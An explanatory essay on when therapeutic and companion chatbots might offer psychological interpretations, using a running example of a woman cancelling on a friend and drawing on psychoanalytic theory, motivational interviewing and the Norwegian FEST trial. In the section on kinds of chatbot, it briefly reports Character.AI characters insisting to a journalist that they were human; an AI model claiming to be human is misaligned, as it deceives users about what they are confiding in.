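# When Therapeutic and Companion Chatbots Should Offer Psychological Interpretations

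## What an interpretation is, and what timing one means

A psychological interpretation is a statement that offers a person a new meaning, reason or pattern for something they feel, think or do, beyond what they have said themselves. Freud, who made the technique central to psychoanalysis, compared it to extracting metal from ore, where the ore is the patient's stray remarks and the metal is the repressed thought. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Interpretation* (Jackson, Hill and colleagues, 2014) quotes this comparison and describes what therapists hope for and fear when they interpret. An interpretation can make a baffling habit easier to understand and give the person some sense of control over it. It can also frighten, anger or sadden them, and student therapists often hold back because they worry that their interpretation will be wrong or come too soon.

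Chatbots can now make the same mistake. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using one for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. A chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text) can write a fluent interpretation of almost anyone after a few messages. It is harder to say whether and when it should, and most of the vocabulary for discussing that question comes from psychotherapy.

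### Six replies to the same message

Clara Hill, a counselling psychologist, defines an interpretation as a statement that "goes beyond what the patient has overtly stated or recognized" and supplies a new meaning, reason or explanation, so that the patient can see the problem differently. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations and Immediate, Intermediate, and Distal Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) quotes her wording as a definition for all schools of therapy. In psychodynamic therapy, which looks for unconscious conflicts behind a person's troubles, the word is used more narrowly to mean making the patient aware of a recurring harmful pattern. But a cognitive therapist who points out a client's underlying belief that everybody leaves is doing something similar.

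The phrase "stated or recognized" is hard to apply because a transcript shows what someone has stated but not what she has recognized. A remark that appears to tell her something new may be something she worked out years ago and never typed.

Suppose a woman has been writing to a chatbot for three weeks. In the first week she says that she would like to see more of her friends, and that she called off dinner with one because the friend took a day to answer. In the second she drops out of a group walk after nobody replies to her question about trains. In the third she writes, "I cancelled on Maya. She took two days to text back and by then I didn't feel like going." One possible interpretation is that she withdraws before she can be rejected. That might be right, but she might also be tired or short of money, or her friends might really be careless with her. The chatbot has only three anecdotes,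 all from her side.

Here are six replies it could make to the message about Maya.

| Kind of reply | What the chatbot could write | What the reply adds |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | "You waited two days, and by the time she answered you no longer wanted to go." | Nothing new: it restates what she expressed |
| Probe for insight | "What do you think happened to the wish to go while you were waiting?" | An open question; any meaning has to come from her |
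| Challenge | "You said you wanted to see more of your friends, and this is the third time you've cancelled." | A discrepancy between things she has already said |
| Interpretation | "I wonder if cancelling is a way to leave before she can turn you down." | A reason she has not given |
| Psychoeducation | "Avoiding a stressful situation brings quick relief, which makes it tempting to avoid the next one." | A fact about people in general |
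| Diagnosis | "This sounds like social anxiety disorder." | The name of a disorder |

The interpretation here is close to a textbook example. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts what therapists and language models do in a session into ten kinds of "move", and its sample interpretation is that withdrawing protects a client from the rejection the client expects. The coding rules classify a move by its function rather than its grammar, so an interpretation phrased as a question is still an interpretation, and opening with "I wonder if" doesn't turn it into a probe. A challenge points to something already visible in what the person has said or done, whereas an interpretation proposes what lies behind it. General information becomes an interpretation once the speaker applies it to this person's own pattern. Baldo and colleagues also warn against interpreting with too little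 context and against wording that implies a diagnosis.

Even with written rules, experts disagree about what counts as an interpretation. Five licensed psychologists independently labelled the same transcripts, and Baldo and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.71 for questions that seek information and 0.65 for reflections and other signs of understanding, but only 0.45 for interpretations and 0.34 for challenges.

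One rater could call "That must have hurt" a reflection of the woman's feelings because it sounds like plain sympathy, while another could call it a small interpretation because she has said nothing about being hurt. Any count of how often chatbots interpret will therefore depend on who does the rating.

### The relationship around an interpretation

Researchers pay special attention to defence interpretations and transference interpretations, partly because a widely used coding scheme, the Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale, singles them out. *Strengths and Limits of Psychodynamic Intervention Rating Scale (PIRS)* (Palmieri, Cimmino Picone and colleagues, 2025) summarises the scale's categories. A defence interpretation points out or explains how a person keeps away a painful thought or feeling, for instance by changing the subject. One example is the candidate interpretation that she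 cancels to spare herself the pain of being turned down.

A transference interpretation concerns how the person experiences the therapist, and often links that experience to other relationships. In a composite case from Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, a patient goes flat in the middle of a story, and the therapist asks whether this has to do with the therapist's glance at the clock. It does, because the glance offended the patient. The therapist explains it, apologises, and then suggests that the patient felt unimportant in the same way with parents who were too busy to listen. A chatbot might say, "You stopped writing for four days after I gave you a short answer. Did that feel like Maya's silence?"

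The term is broad, though. *Manual for transference work scale* (Ulberg, Amlo and Høglend, 2014) distinguishes five kinds of transference intervention. At the mild end, the therapist remarks on what is happening between therapist and patient, or asks what the patient thinks of the therapy. At the other end, the therapist links the patient's behaviour in the session to a pattern that may go back to childhood. A finding about "transference interpretations" can therefore be based on remarks that few patients would find intrusive, or on ones that many would.

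Whether a patient will put up with an intrusive remark depends partly on the alliance. Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, describe it as agreement between therapist and patient on the goals and tasks of the work, together with a bond of trust and respect. A rupture is a strain in the alliance. It can be a confrontation, where the patient complains or tries to take control, or a withdrawal, where the patient shuts down, avoids the topic or hides their feelings. The patient who went flat after the glance at the clock had withdrawn, and the therapist's apology began a repair, which means acknowledging the rupture and restoring the alliance. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (2024) lists taking at least part of the responsibility as a core step.

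Withdrawal makes it hard to judge how an interpretation went, because it can look like agreement. If the woman answers "yeah, maybe", she may be thinking it over or closing the subject.

An outright "no" is no easier to read. It may be a defensive reaction, which is denial, argument, a change of subject or withdrawal that protects a person from what they have just heard. It may also be reactance, the psychologists' term for pushing back against a message, true or false, because it seems to threaten one's freedom to think or choose for oneself. And sometimes the person says no because the interpretation is wrong. Treating every denial as a defence would make an interpretation impossible to refute.

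Readiness means how able a person is, at a given moment, to consider an interpretation and use it. The correct answer to a reading quiz question in the course that Jackson and colleagues studied was that clients often develop the most helpful interpretations together with the helper, when the client is ready. One wrong answer was that these interpretations can occur at any time. Readiness can change within an hour, whereas the quality of a person's object relations, a clinician's rating of how mature and mutual someone's lifelong relationships have been, describes something much more lasting.

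### Which turn, which part of the session, which stage

Advice to "wait for the right moment" can refer to a turn in the conversation, a part of the session, or a stage of the relationship. A moment can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another, so it helps to distinguish them.

At the level of the turn, timing means how well an interpretation follows from what came just before it. Ulberg and colleagues have raters score timing from 0 to 4, based on how naturally the transference intervention connects to the preceding material and how precise and striking it is. They found no clear examples of bad timing in their own trial's transcripts and had to make some up. Perhaps those therapists seldom misjudged the moment. But the score measures fit with the preceding talk, and a patient can respond badly to a remark that fits perfectly, which is why the same scale rates the patient's response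 separately. Judged by fit alone, the message about Maya is an excellent place for the interpretation about cancelling.

Zilcha-Mano and colleagues relay the advice to interpret around the middle of a session. Near the beginning, therapist and patient may not yet have a strong enough working bond that day to support an interpretation, and at the end there is no time left to work through what it might mean.

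Over the course of a relationship, the usual advice is to wait until a sufficiently strong alliance has formed before offering interpretations. Hill's model of helping follows a similar order. *Training Undergraduate Students to Use Insight Skills* (Hill, Spangler and colleagues, 2014) describes helpers starting with exploration, where they use reflections, then moving to insight, where they use challenges, probes for insight and interpretations, and finally to action. Hill and colleagues teach students not to apply the skills rigidly.

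Another rule is to offer roughly one or two transference interpretations per session. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues list it among clinical suggestions that still need empirical support, along with the advice about mid-session timing and about waiting for an alliance. Theorists disagree about waiting, with some favouring transference interpretations early in treatment, and the outcome studies in the same review are mixed. For the number, the review cites a 2008 report from the Norwegian trial that Ulberg and colleagues describe. That trial compared therapy containing a low to moderate amount of transference interpretation with therapy containing none, so it cannot show whether four in a session would be worse than two. The rule also doesn't cover the remark about cancelling, which isn't a transference interpretation. For interpretations in general, the advice is only that there shouldn't be many.

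### What changes with a chatbot

The woman could be writing to any of several kinds of system. A therapeutic chatbot is one its makers offer as treatment or support for mental health problems. Dartmouth College's Therabot is a current example. *Michael Heinz outlines vision for AI mental health care* (Hughes, 2026), published in August, covers the psychiatrist behind it and his plans.

A companion chatbot is one that its makers offer as a friend, partner or confidant. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a product built around a persistent character and a continuing relationship rather than a task. Character.AI is among the best known. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported the company's bankruptcy in October. Its characters were still answering in November, however, when Phillips recorded two of them insisting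 that they were human (*The Ticker Tape*).

General assistants such as ChatGPT aren't designed to be therapists or friends, but people use them for support anyway. According to *AI's Secret 31% Find Friends With These 5 Tools* (Chen, 2026), a September 2026 study from Elon University found that 27% of American adult internet users engage socially or emotionally with systems like ChatGPT and Claude.

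Users agree to different things with different kinds of chatbot. Someone who signs up for Therabot has at least accepted help with a problem. The woman with the cancelled plans may only want to grumble about Maya, to a companion or to an assistant she opened to draft an email. An alliance in the clinical sense includes agreement on goals and tasks, and she may have something like a bond with the chatbot without that agreement. The advice to wait until the alliance is strong enough is therefore unclear in her case, because she may have had three weeks of friendly chat without any shared understanding that the chatbot is there to interpret her feelings and behavior.

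A chat also has no set length. In the Norwegian trial, patients saw a therapist for 45 minutes once a week, for up to 40 sessions, so everyone knew roughly when the middle of a session was. In a chat, the woman may write for another hour or put the phone down after the next reply. If that reply is an interpretation, she is alone with it until she chooses to come back.

A text chatbot also has only the user's messages and their timing to go on. The therapist in the clock story asked a question because the patient suddenly seemed inert and distant. In a text chat, the same change might show up as a shorter message or a longer gap, or not at all, and a gap can also mean that the patient stopped typing to board a bus.

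Stored memory helps a chatbot make interpretations, up to a point. Chen reports that Character.AI and Replika, another companion app, keep details from past conversations. Without these details, the message about Maya would look like a single cancelled evening, and there would be no pattern to interpret. A chatbot that has them can also compare the user's exact words from the first week with those from the third. She may find that impressive, or she may feel watched, particularly if she had forgotten saying them.

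A personal agent, meaning an assistant that can act for its user without a new prompt each time, may also start the conversation. It could bring up the cancellations on a Tuesday morning when she has written nothing. The interpretation then doesn't respond to anything she has just said, and the agent has no sign of what state she is in when she reads it.

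## What clinical theories say about when to interpret

In his 1910 paper *Observations on 'Wild' Psycho-Analysis* (in his *Collected Papers*), Freud described a divorced woman in her late forties who had come to him with anxiety and a complaint about another doctor. The doctor had told her that sexual frustration was causing the anxiety, and that she could return to her husband, take a lover or satisfy herself. She would not go back to her husband and found the alternatives repugnant, so she had decided that she was incurable. Freud pointed out that he had only her account, and that patients often misreport what their doctors say. But if her account was accurate, Freud thought the doctor had misunderstood psychoanalytic theory and spoken far too soon.

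### Freud's two conditions

The doctor had treated her as someone who lacked information. In Freud's theory, a patient does not know certain things about himself because he has repressed them, and an inner resistance keeps them out of awareness. Telling him about them does not remove the resistance. Freud compared it to handing out menus in a famine, and said it regularly makes the symptoms worse. He therefore advised analysts to wait until preparatory work has brought the repressed material close to the patient's own thoughts, and until the patient is too attached to the analyst to leave treatment.

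*On Beginning the Treatment* (Freud, 1913) turns this into advice for the opening weeks. The patient's attachment to the analyst mostly needs time and serious interest, though the analyst can spoil it by moralising or by speaking up for someone the patient is in conflict with, as a chatbot would if it defended Maya's slow reply. Even late in treatment, the analyst should hold back an explanation until the patient "has only one short step more to make" to reach it alone. An explanation given on short acquaintance arouses violent opposition whether or not it is right, and Freud thought the opposition was stronger when it was right.

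Freud treated a girl who had forgotten a sexual experience that her mother had witnessed. Each time he repeated the mother's story to her, she had a hysterical attack and forgot the story again. He also found that premature explanations could end a treatment because they brought relief. So if the woman with the cancelled plans replies "wow, that's so true" and closes the app, she may have finished with the subject.

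All this is one man's recollection of his own practice, and he didn't compare patients who heard an explanation early with similar patients who heard it late. His recollections also don't all point the same way. In the 1910 essay Freud admits that clumsy interpretations often did good in the end, after the patient had got worse and abused the doctor. He even thought the anxious woman's doctor had helped her more than a respected authority would have by giving her a wrong physical diagnosis. If he was right, an angry reply is weak evidence of how someone will be doing in a few months.

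Freud considered it a handicap for analyst and patient to know each other before treatment, because the patient arrives with already formed feelings about the analyst, who has missed the chance to watch them develop. He would probably have seen three weeks of friendly chat with a companion chatbot as that kind of acquaintance, so the chatbot may not meet the attachment condition as easily as it seems to.

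### Strachey's small doses

Freud explained why early interpretations fail, and James Strachey, his English translator, tried to explain how successful ones work. *The Nature of the Therapeutic Action of Psycho-Analysis* (Strachey, 1934) starts by describing a vicious circle in which a neurotic person expects other people to be hostile and becomes angry in self-defence. He then internalises an image of the other person as hostile, which makes his conscience (the super-ego) harsher and the next person seem more frightening.

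What Strachey calls a mutative interpretation, meaning one that produces lasting change, breaks the circle like this:

1. The patient gives the analyst some of the authority of his own conscience.
2. The analyst uses that authority to let a small amount of anger become conscious.
3. Because the analyst is the person in the room, the patient feels the anger towards the analyst.
4. The patient notices that the analyst is not behaving like the hostile figure he had imagined.
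5. The image he takes in this time is milder, so he has a little less to fear from the next person.

The fourth step fails easily, and Strachey's rules on timing are meant to prevent that. The dose has to be small, because a patient flooded with anger or anxiety can no longer tell the real analyst from the imagined one. The interpretation also has to concern a feeling that is active at that moment, which Strachey calls the "point of urgency". An overdose can cause an anxiety attack, provoke anger without insight or end the treatment. It can also produce no visible reaction, which Strachey suspected was sometimes the sign of a larger overdose.

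He believed that only transference interpretations could complete the sequence. The remark that the woman cancels before Maya can turn her down is about somebody who isn't there, so on his view it is less likely to change anything. It is also riskier, since the chatbot can't easily tell whether the woman has reached the fourth step. Asking about the four days she stopped writing after a short answer would be more likely to help, if she still feels something about that answer.

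In Strachey's theory, some replies that look safer than an interpretation can also cause problems. Reassurance encourages the patient to see the analyst as an ideally good figure, but this figure is still imagined, and the fourth step requires a real one. A companion that is warm whatever the user writes would always have this problem. Early in an analysis, even a question can stir up a feeling that nobody then helps the patient sort out, which Strachey calls a "blindfold interpretation". When a deep feeling is already breaking through, he thought interpreting it might be safer than soothing the patient or changing the subject.

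### From the surface down

The Viennese analyst Otto Fenichel gave students a more practical rule in *Problems of Psychoanalytic Technique* (1941), which was to work from the surface towards the depths and interpret a defence before the thing it defends against. A patient can observe a defence in her own behaviour, but she has only the analyst's word for a hidden wish or fear until the defence relaxes. If the analyst names the fear first, the defence is still active, so she denies the fear or accepts it only as an interesting theory.

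The interpretation "Cancelling is a way to leave before she can turn you down" breaks Fenichel's rule because it names the defence (leaving first) and the fear (being turned down) together. A version that followed the rule would begin with "When a reply is slow, you seem to settle the matter yourself" and mention the fear only after the user had recognised the habit.

Wilhelm Reich had argued for a similar order and warned that an analyst who digs things up at random can wreck a case, as a clumsy archaeologist wrecks a site. Strachey was less worried, and answered that a patient is alive, so the layers will form again if the analyst lets them.

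Much of this survives in current advice. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues relay suggestions that therapists stay close to the surface of consciousness, make the reasoning behind an interpretation clear and offer it as a tentative hypothesis. Some writers they cite nearly reverse Strachey's preference, advising therapists to start with patterns outside the therapy and turn to the transference only after the patient has become curious about those patterns.

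Donald Winnicott, a British paediatrician and analyst, wrote in "The Use of an Object" (1969) that he was appalled at how much deep change he had prevented or delayed, in patients of a certain kind, through "my personal need to interpret". If the analyst can wait, he wrote, the patient reaches the understanding creatively and with joy. Even a correct interpretation can therefore do harm if the analyst offers it before the patient reaches it. Winnicott still interpreted, but mainly to show patients the limits of his understanding.

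An analyst can hold back by staying silent, but a chatbot normally has to answer every message. The closest it can come to following Winnicott's advice is to offer a short reflection or ask an open question, leaving out the clever remark about cancelling.

### The case for going early

Strachey noticed that analysts gave each other contradictory warnings. They were told they would lose the patient if they interpreted too soon, but also if they failed to interpret promptly and deeply. Habib Davanloo, a psychiatrist in Montreal who studied videotapes of his sessions for decades, built a treatment on the second warning.

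Davanloo thought most patients were too well defended for patience to work. *Davanloo's Intensive Short-term Dynamic Psychotherapy* (2011) states that 95% of patients arrive highly or very highly resistant, and that the method aims to remove this resistance, preferably in the first interviews. According to Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, therapists interpret defences early to create pressure, so that the patient feels the warded-off emotions quickly and completely.

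Davanloo also thought that waiting did harm. He saw the "transference neurosis", in which the patient's old conflicts re-form around the analyst, as a purely destructive result of too little pressure, whereas Freud valued it because it made those conflicts available for study. *The Early Work of Davanloo* illustrates this with a patient, herself a 55-year-old therapist, who had come to idealise and comply with her previous therapist during three years of treatment. In her second interview, Davanloo tells her that her mother was a puppet of her grandmother, "like catatonia". She objects, becomes anxious and says that she is angry with him. She then describes a violent fantasy of attacking him, which gives way to intense guilt and a vivid image of her grandmother.

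The article presents this as a breakthrough, but the patient was a therapist who had joined a training programme in the method. Her colleagues were also watching, so she knew what kind of response Davanloo wanted. Her case doesn't tell us how someone unfamiliar with the method would respond to such pressure. *The Emergence of Psychodynamic Psychotherapy* describes his pressure and challenge as techniques that a therapist should tailor and time properly. Davanloo was watching her body, and twice remarked that she had just sighed. A text chatbot that copied the pressure couldn't observe such signs.

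Otto Kernberg, who worked with borderline patients, had a different reason for starting early. These patients can switch within days from seeing the therapist as a rescuer to seeing them as a persecutor, and the switch may end the treatment. Waiting for a solid alliance makes little sense if the patient's distorted picture of the therapist prevents one from forming. Kernberg would therefore agree firm rules for the treatment and then name the distortion early, particularly when it was hostile. The Norwegian trial gives his view some support, since transference work there was associated with better results in patients with more interpersonal problems.

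Freud and Kernberg disagree about what makes an interpretation bearable. Freud relied on an existing bond between patient and therapist, while Kernberg expected the interpretation to help create that bond. But Kernberg's approach assumed a treatment whose rules the patient had accepted, and the woman writing about Maya has not accepted any such rules.

### Theories that start from the person's own aims

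Joseph Weiss and Harold Sampson, who led a research group in San Francisco, thought the length of the relationship mattered less than whether an interpretation helped the patient. In their control-mastery theory, set out in *The Psychoanalytic Process* (1986), people suffer from harmful beliefs formed in childhood, such as "if I need things, people will tire of me". The patient wants to disprove the belief and has a partly unconscious plan for doing so, which includes testing the therapist. For example, she may ask for something and watch whether the therapist seems burdened. An interpretation that fits the plan should make her bolder and less anxious, and one that supports the belief should make her more guarded, whether it comes in the first session or after a year.

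If the woman believes that friends tire of her, the remark about cancelling could help by suggesting that she has been acting on a prediction she never checks. But if she grew up believing that she must always be available and has no right to be annoyed, cancelling on a careless friend would be progress, and the same remark would imply that standing up for herself is a symptom. Her three anecdotes fit both beliefs. In later studies of interpretations that fit a patient's plan, clinicians first wrote down the plan based on early sessions. A few chat messages may not be enough to do that.

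William Stiles and colleagues (1990) proposed the assimilation model, in which a person comes to terms with a painful experience by degrees. The scale that grew out of it has eight levels:

| Level | State of the problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | Warded off: the person is unaware of it |
| 1 | Unwanted thoughts: the person avoids the subject |
| 2 | Vague awareness: the person feels distress but can't say what is wrong |
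| 3 | Problem statement: the person can name a problem to work on |
| 4 | Understanding: the person sees why it happens |
| 5 | Application: the person tries the understanding out |
| 6 | Problem solution: the person has found a way of handling it |
| 7 | Mastery: the person handles it without thinking |

Help works best just ahead of the person's current level. Stiles and his collaborators borrowed this idea from Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who described the gap between what a child can do alone and with help. It resembles Freud's "one short step", but it gives a rater something to look for. An interpretation offers the understanding of level 4, so the person should already be near level 3. When she writes "By then I didn't feel like going", she isn't stating a problem. If she wrote "Why do I keep doing this?", she would be at level 3, and the remark about cancelling would be the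 next step.

Motivational interviewing gives another reason to wait. William Miller began developing it in the early 1980s from his work with problem drinkers, and later extended it with Stephen Rollnick. An ambivalent person already has the arguments for both sides. When a counsellor argues for one side, the client naturally argues for the other, and people tend to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say. If the chatbot explains that the woman is avoiding rejection, she will probably reply that Maya is unreliable and become more convinced of it. Experiments on confrontation and reactance offer evidence about how often this happens.

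Miller and Rollnick encourage counsellors to go beyond repeating what the client said and offer "complex reflections", which guess at an unspoken meaning, such as "Part of you was looking forward to it." Some of these are interpretations under Hill's definition, though mild ones. The method rules out arguing for an explanation that the client hasn't asked for. Pushback is a sign that the counsellor should change course, and in 2013 Miller and Rollnick largely gave up the word "resistance" because it blamed the client for something the client and counsellor had produced together.

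### Whether a "no" can count against an interpretation

Suppose the chatbot makes its remark and the woman answers, "No, I was just tired." Miller would take that as a reason to back off. An analyst could call it resistance, which makes the interpretation impossible to refute. A critic once told Freud that analysts play "Heads I win, tails you lose" with their patients, and Freud replied at length in *Constructions in Analysis* (1937). The paper is mainly about constructions, which are larger claims about a patient's forgotten past, but its defence also covers interpretations.

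Freud concedes that a patient's "no" is rarely enough to make an analyst give up an idea, since it may express resistance or mean that the analyst has found only part of the truth. But he doesn't trust a "yes" either, because agreeing can be a convenient way to close the subject. He trusts indirect confirmation, such as new memories that extend the idea, the remark "I'd never have thought of that", or a telling slip of the tongue. One patient meant to dismiss a fee by saying that ten dollars meant nothing to him, but said "ten shillings". A wrong idea leaves the patient unaffected, and in that case the analyst should eventually admit the mistake. Until then, the analyst should treat the idea as a conjecture and not argue with a patient who denies it.

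A little probability shows how far this defence works. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

odds after a "no" = odds before × P(no | right) / P(no | wrong)

where P(no | right) is how often people reject a correct interpretation and P(no | wrong) is how often they reject a mistaken one. Say the chatbot gives its idea a 40% chance of being right. If people reject half of correct interpretations and 70% of mistaken ones, a "no" should lower its confidence to about 32%. If they reject both equally often, a "no" changes nothing, but then a "yes" changes nothing either. Freud accepts both halves of that in 1937, so the charge of "Heads I win" isn't quite fair to him.

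It is fairer to read Freud's 1913 remark that a true guess meets more violent resistance as meaning that people reject correct interpretations more often than mistaken ones. If a chatbot is 40% confident in an interpretation, and people reject 70% of correct interpretations and 50% of mistaken ones, a "no" should raise its confidence to 48% and a "yes" should lower it to 29%. Yet analysts probably rarely became less confident in an interpretation because the patient agreed with it.

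The weakness in Freud's 1937 defence is that it leaves little evidence that could count against the analyst. If symptoms worsen in a patient with a strong sense of guilt, Freud also takes this as a sign that the construction was right. The main evidence of error is then indifference, and he allows that even an indifferent patient may react later. So if the woman sends a thumbs-up and starts talking about her boiler, Freud would suspect that the interpretation was wrong, while Strachey would have to consider that it was too much for her.

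In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum rejected Karl Popper's claim that psychoanalysis is unfalsifiable. He argued that its main problem is contaminated evidence from the consulting room. The analyst has been influencing the patient for months, perhaps without either of them noticing, so the patient's new memories and fitting associations can't independently confirm the analyst's idea.

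Later memory research makes it hard to accept that an analyst's incorrect constructions produce no false insights. Freud had insisted that the danger of leading patients astray by suggestion was greatly exaggerated, and that it had never happened in his practice. Gagnon (1967) reports that analysts commonly shared his confidence, believing that incorrect constructions "fall on barren ground". But in 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults an invented story about being lost in a shopping mall as children, and about a quarter came to remember it at least in part.

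Grünbaum also criticised a second defence, which he found in Freud's lectures of 1916–17 and named the Tally Argument. It holds that a patient gets lastingly better only if the analyst's ideas "tally" with something real in the patient, so cures are evidence that the interpretations were correct. The argument assumes that a lasting cure requires correct insight and that only analysis can supply it. But neurotic patients also recover under rival treatments and with no treatment. Evidence against the argument also came from within psychoanalysis. Strachey cites Edward Glover's suggestion that a slightly inexact interpretation can relieve a patient by helping him repress the truth more efficiently.

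Several philosophers and analysts answered Grünbaum:

- David Sachs, in "In Fairness to Freud" (1989), argued that Freud never staked everything on cures, and drew much of his evidence from dreams, slips and everyday life.
- Jim Hopkins argued that we routinely work out people's motives from how well a motive fits what they do, without running experiments, and that psychoanalysis extends this ordinary skill.
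- Marshall Edelson held that a single case can test an interpretation, if the analyst says beforehand what should happen and which rival explanations the result would exclude.

Hopkins has a point about ordinary life, but the skill he describes depends on knowing a good deal about the person, and a chatbot that has heard three anecdotes doesn't know enough. A language model can also make a wrong motive fit the anecdotes as easily as a right one. Edelson's answer is the most useful here because it requires a prediction. Weiss and Sampson's group took this approach. Some judges rated how well an interpretation fitted the patient's plan, and others, who hadn't seen those ratings, judged what the patient did next. A patient may still become bolder because the therapist was encouraging, so this method doesn't rule out suggestion, but it can produce evidence against the theory.

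A therapist can also avoid the problem by claiming less. *Short-term Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy* treats constructions as "clarification of experience" rather than as recovered memories. If an interpretation is only a suggested way to make sense of things, the woman's "no, I was just tired" carries more weight, because she is the one who has to find it useful. Whichever theory is right about what her "no" means, Freud himself advised against arguing with it.

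### What each theory predicts for the woman and Maya

None of these writers had a chatbot in mind, so the predictions below stretch their theories to fit one. The predictions cover the remark about cancelling in two cases, after one cancelled plan and after three. Under most of the theories, the chatbot should still not make the remark in week three, even though it follows naturally from her message.

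| Theory | If the chatbot says it in week one | If the chatbot says it in week three |
|---|---|---|
| Freud | She rejects it and may not come back: there is no attachment yet | Still likely to fail: she has a bond of sorts, but she is more than one step from the idea |
| Strachey | Little lasting change, because the friend is absent | The same; a remark about her feelings towards the chatbot could do more, if they are active now |
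| Fenichel | She dismisses a fear that she cannot observe | She may recognise the habit of cancelling, but not yet the fear behind it |
| Winnicott | It takes away a discovery that she might have made | The loss is greater, because she is closer to making it |
| Davanloo | Pressing her on the avoidance brings up feeling, if someone can monitor her anxiety | The pressure can still work, but her defences have had two more weeks to settle into the relationship |
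| Kernberg | Little benefit, unless she already sees the chatbot in a distorted way; then that comes first | The same, and more urgent if she has begun to idealise or distrust the chatbot |
| Control-mastery | She opens up if it counters her harmful belief and becomes guarded if it supports the belief | The same, though three episodes allow a better guess at the belief |
| Assimilation model | It passes her by, because she has not named a problem | Still too far ahead; pointing out the repetition should help more |
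| Motivational interviewing | She defends the decision to cancel | She defends it with more examples, unless she has asked what the chatbot thinks |

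## Trials that gave or withheld interpretations at random

Freud expected an interpretation to fail if the patient barely trusted the therapist, whereas Kernberg thought it could help create that trust. Observing ordinary therapy can't settle the disagreement, because therapists don't interpret equally often with all patients. In *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* (2014), the Oslo psychiatrist Per Høglend counts eight studies in which more frequent transference interpretations went with worse outcomes, but he notes that therapists also make more of them when a patient is difficult or hostile. He and his colleagues had therefore run a trial that randomly assigned patients to therapy with or without these interpretations.

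### One ingredient removed

The First Experimental Study of Transference-interpretations (FEST) was a dismantling trial, in which both groups receive the same treatment except for one ingredient. If the groups fare differently, that ingredient is probably the cause. A comparison of two whole therapies can't isolate a cause this way because the therapies differ in many ways.

Høglend, Amlo and colleagues (2006) reported the first results in *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*. They recruited 100 outpatients with depression, anxiety, personality disorders or relationship problems. On average, the patients had lived with their main problem for about nine years. The researchers randomly assigned 52 to a year of weekly psychodynamic therapy with transference interpretations and 48 to the same therapy without them. Seven therapists, each with at least ten years'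 experience, treated patients in both groups. They had practised both versions of the therapy for up to four years beforehand. The patients didn't know which technique the trial was testing.

In the transference group, the therapists aimed for one to three transference interpretations a session. In the comparison group, they left themselves out of their interpretations. Høglend and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who complains that a colleague isn't doing her share of the work and has had a headache since the last session. A therapist in the comparison group could suggest that the headache builds up because the patient finds it hard to tell the colleague this directly. A therapist in the transference group could ask whether the patient also feels that the therapist isn't doing a fair share, and finds that hard to say.

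Both groups therefore heard interpretations. Raters who listened to about 450 recorded sessions scored work on outside relationships at 13.5 out of 20 in the comparison group and 12.0 in the transference group. The scores for work on the relationship with the therapist were 0.9 and 8.1. Therapists in either group could have made the remark that the woman cancels before Maya can turn her down, so we can't learn from FEST whether it would help her. The trial is more relevant to the question about her four days of silence after the chatbot's short answer.

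On average, the transference interpretations made no detectable difference. For the main measure, the Psychodynamic Functioning Scales, clinicians scored patients from 0 to 100 on family relationships, friendships, romantic relationships, tolerance for feelings, insight and problem solving. Over the year, average scores rose from 62.9 to 69.7 among patients who heard transference interpretations and from 63.3 to 69.4 among the others. Both groups continued to improve after treatment ended, and their scores were still similar three years later. The trial was big enough to detect an average difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a small one.

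### The patients who were supposed to do badly

Before treatment, a clinician interviewed each patient for two hours, and at least three clinicians rated the quality of the patient's object relations on a scale from 1 to 8. Høglend and colleagues had chosen this rating in advance as a possible moderator, a characteristic that changes how much a treatment helps. They expected patients with more mature relationships to gain the most from transference interpretations. This was the standard view. In his editorial on the trial, *When Is Transference Work Useful in Dynamic Psychotherapy?* (2006), Glen Gabbard connects it with the idea that such patients can form a solid alliance.

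The result went the other way. A moderator analysis doesn't only compare two averages. It fits a line that lets the advantage of the treatment rise or fall with the characteristic. With the coefficients that Høglend and colleagues report, the estimated advantage of transference interpretations on the functioning scales, in points per half-year of treatment, is roughly

advantage = 4.5 − 0.8 × Q

where Q is the quality of object relations. For a patient rated 4, this gives about 2.6 points over the whole year. For a patient rated 6 it gives a disadvantage of about 0.6 points, and the line crosses zero at about 5.6.

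Among the 44 patients rated below 5, the researchers also directly compared the 25 who had heard transference interpretations with the 19 who had not. In the table, *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and 0.5 counts as moderate.

| When clinicians rated the patients | Advantage in points | 90% confidence interval | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 3.1 | 0.1 to 6.0 | 0.54 |
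| One year later | 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.9 | 0.55 |
| Three years later | 2.2 | −1.1 to 5.4 | 0.37 |

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Høglend and colleagues allowed 10% for the moderator and subgroup analyses, because a real effect is easy to miss in small groups. They set this threshold beforehand, but the differences at the end of treatment (p = 0.09) and a year later (p = 0.08) would not be significant at the usual 5%. The difference at three years is not significant at either threshold.

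A looser threshold also produces more false positives. In the first report, the researchers tested two moderators, object relations and personality disorder, on four outcome measures. If neither moderator had any real effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 57%. The measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 10%.

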